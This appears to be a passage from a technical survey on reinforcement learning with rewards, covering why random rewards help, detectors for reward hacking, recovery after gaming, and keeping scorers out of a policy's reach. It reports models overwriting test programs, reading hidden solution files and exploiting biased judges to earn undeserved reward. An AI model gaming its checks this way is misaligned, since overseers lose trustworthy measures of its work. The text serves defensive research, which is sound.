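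Researchers still disagree about why random rewards favour any habit at all. The 2026 revision by Shao and colleagues attributes it to clipping, which holds back rare tokens much more than common ones. With the usual clipping fraction of 0.2, a token at probability 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, which has no effect because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Random updates could therefore strengthen common behaviour more than rare behaviour. In the revision's experiments without clipping, the gains became a matter of chance. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains, which depend on the strength of the model and also appear outside the Qwen family.

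*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the effect to test problems in the training data. On newly generated calculations, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily only with correct rewards, while random rewards gave small, unstable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that uninformative rewards make the model retrieve stored answers.

Memorised answers cannot fully explain the gains from random rewards, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also found such gains on synthetic problems with some versions of OLMo-2. They then trained two versions of the model, saved at different points of its original training, on the same rollouts and random rewards. On one set of rollouts, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average over 16 runs and the later one 4.5, so the difference must come from the model's starting state.

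For someone designing a reward, the spread between runs matters more than the theory. One of those 16 runs took the later version from 13.5% to 80.0%, although the average gain was only 4.5 points. With a single control run, a designer could therefore mistake a good reward for a useless one, or the reverse. A reliable test needs several seeds, preferably with models from two families and test questions written after the models' training data was collected.

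### Automatic detection

Published detection rates for programs that flag reward gaming are uneven. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model that looks for hacks in the work of coding agents. Showing it ten attempts at once raised its F1, averaged over categories, from 0.45 to 0.63, but its F1 stayed between 0 and 0.4 on hacks that can be recognized only by understanding the task. In another study, an auditing agent flagged all six runs in which a policy had exploited a biased judge, but six runs is a small sample, and the survey describing this result gives no false-alarm rate.

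Other methods use the model's gradients or internal activations. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) computes the weight change that would make each response more likely and compresses it into a short list of numbers for a detector. Gupta and Joshi also describe a team that found a pattern in a model's activations that correlated with hacking. When the team lowered the advantage of rollouts with this pattern, the share of hacked rollouts fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, but the share of the model's programs that worked rose only from 1.2% to 12.0%.

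### Repair after gaming

Training should stop once the reward and the independent metric clearly diverge. Repairing the rule removes the incentive to exploit it, but doesn't undo the behavior the policy has already learned. If only 2.2% of answers are correct, as in the experiment by Moya and colleagues, a repaired binary reward gives every rollout zero in at least 84% of groups of eight, which leaves the policy almost nothing to learn from. The repaired rule can also have new faults, so it has to pass the whole test set again.

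Removing the affected samples is quicker when the fault is in the data, such as wrong reference answers or weak tests. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst sets of code tests in one dataset removed about half of the undeserved reward. Deleting samples changes the task mix and, like a new rule, does not undo what the policy has already learned.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint undoes the exploit if the checkpoint predates the change in behaviour, which can begin before accuracy falls. In the invented log, accuracy peaks at step 100, but the policy already selects an average of 2.3 options by then, so an earlier checkpoint is safer. If the rule stays the same, the exploit will probably return. Reusing saved rollouts from the abandoned run is also risky. In one experiment in the survey, researchers trained six models on example solutions, only 1.2% of which contained hacking,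 and two of the models began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Filtering the examples by true correctness removed the problem.

The safest sequence is to repair the rule and the data, repeat the tests, and restart from a clean checkpoint. If a restart is impractical, hand-checking some of the accepted answers may be enough. Moya and colleagues used such checks to lower the probability of wrong accepted answers without slowing the rise in acceptance. Checking a quarter of the accepted answers raised correctness to 95.2%, and checking all of them raised it to 97.2%. Their task had one simple exploit and the labels were always right, so a real run would probably need more checking.

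### Keeping the scorer out of reach

If the policy can alter the scoring code or read the reference answers, it can earn full marks without doing the task. A policy that only writes text has no such access, but one that runs code or uses tools might. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which two of eight models learned to exploit a test program they could overwrite, without ever seeing an example. Attempts can fail and become rarer before one succeeds, so a decline in attempts does not mean the danger has passed.

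The scorer should run on a separate machine that receives the finished answer and returns only a number. Reference answers should not be in any file, search index or website that the policy can open. If the task needs visible tests, the code should restore them from a clean copy before scoring. Gupta and Joshi report that hardening the graders of tool-use tasks cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success.

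Planted loopholes can show whether a policy tries to access answers it should not see. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) adds them to text games, for example as a hidden solution file, and records a hack whenever a model opens it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies a similar method to command-line tasks. In a training run, a designer could store a deliberately wrong reference answer, such as 417 for a sum that equals 12, and exclude that prompt from the update. A rollout that answers 417 has almost certainly seen the file. The trap detects only this route, so the scorer and policy still need to be kept separate.
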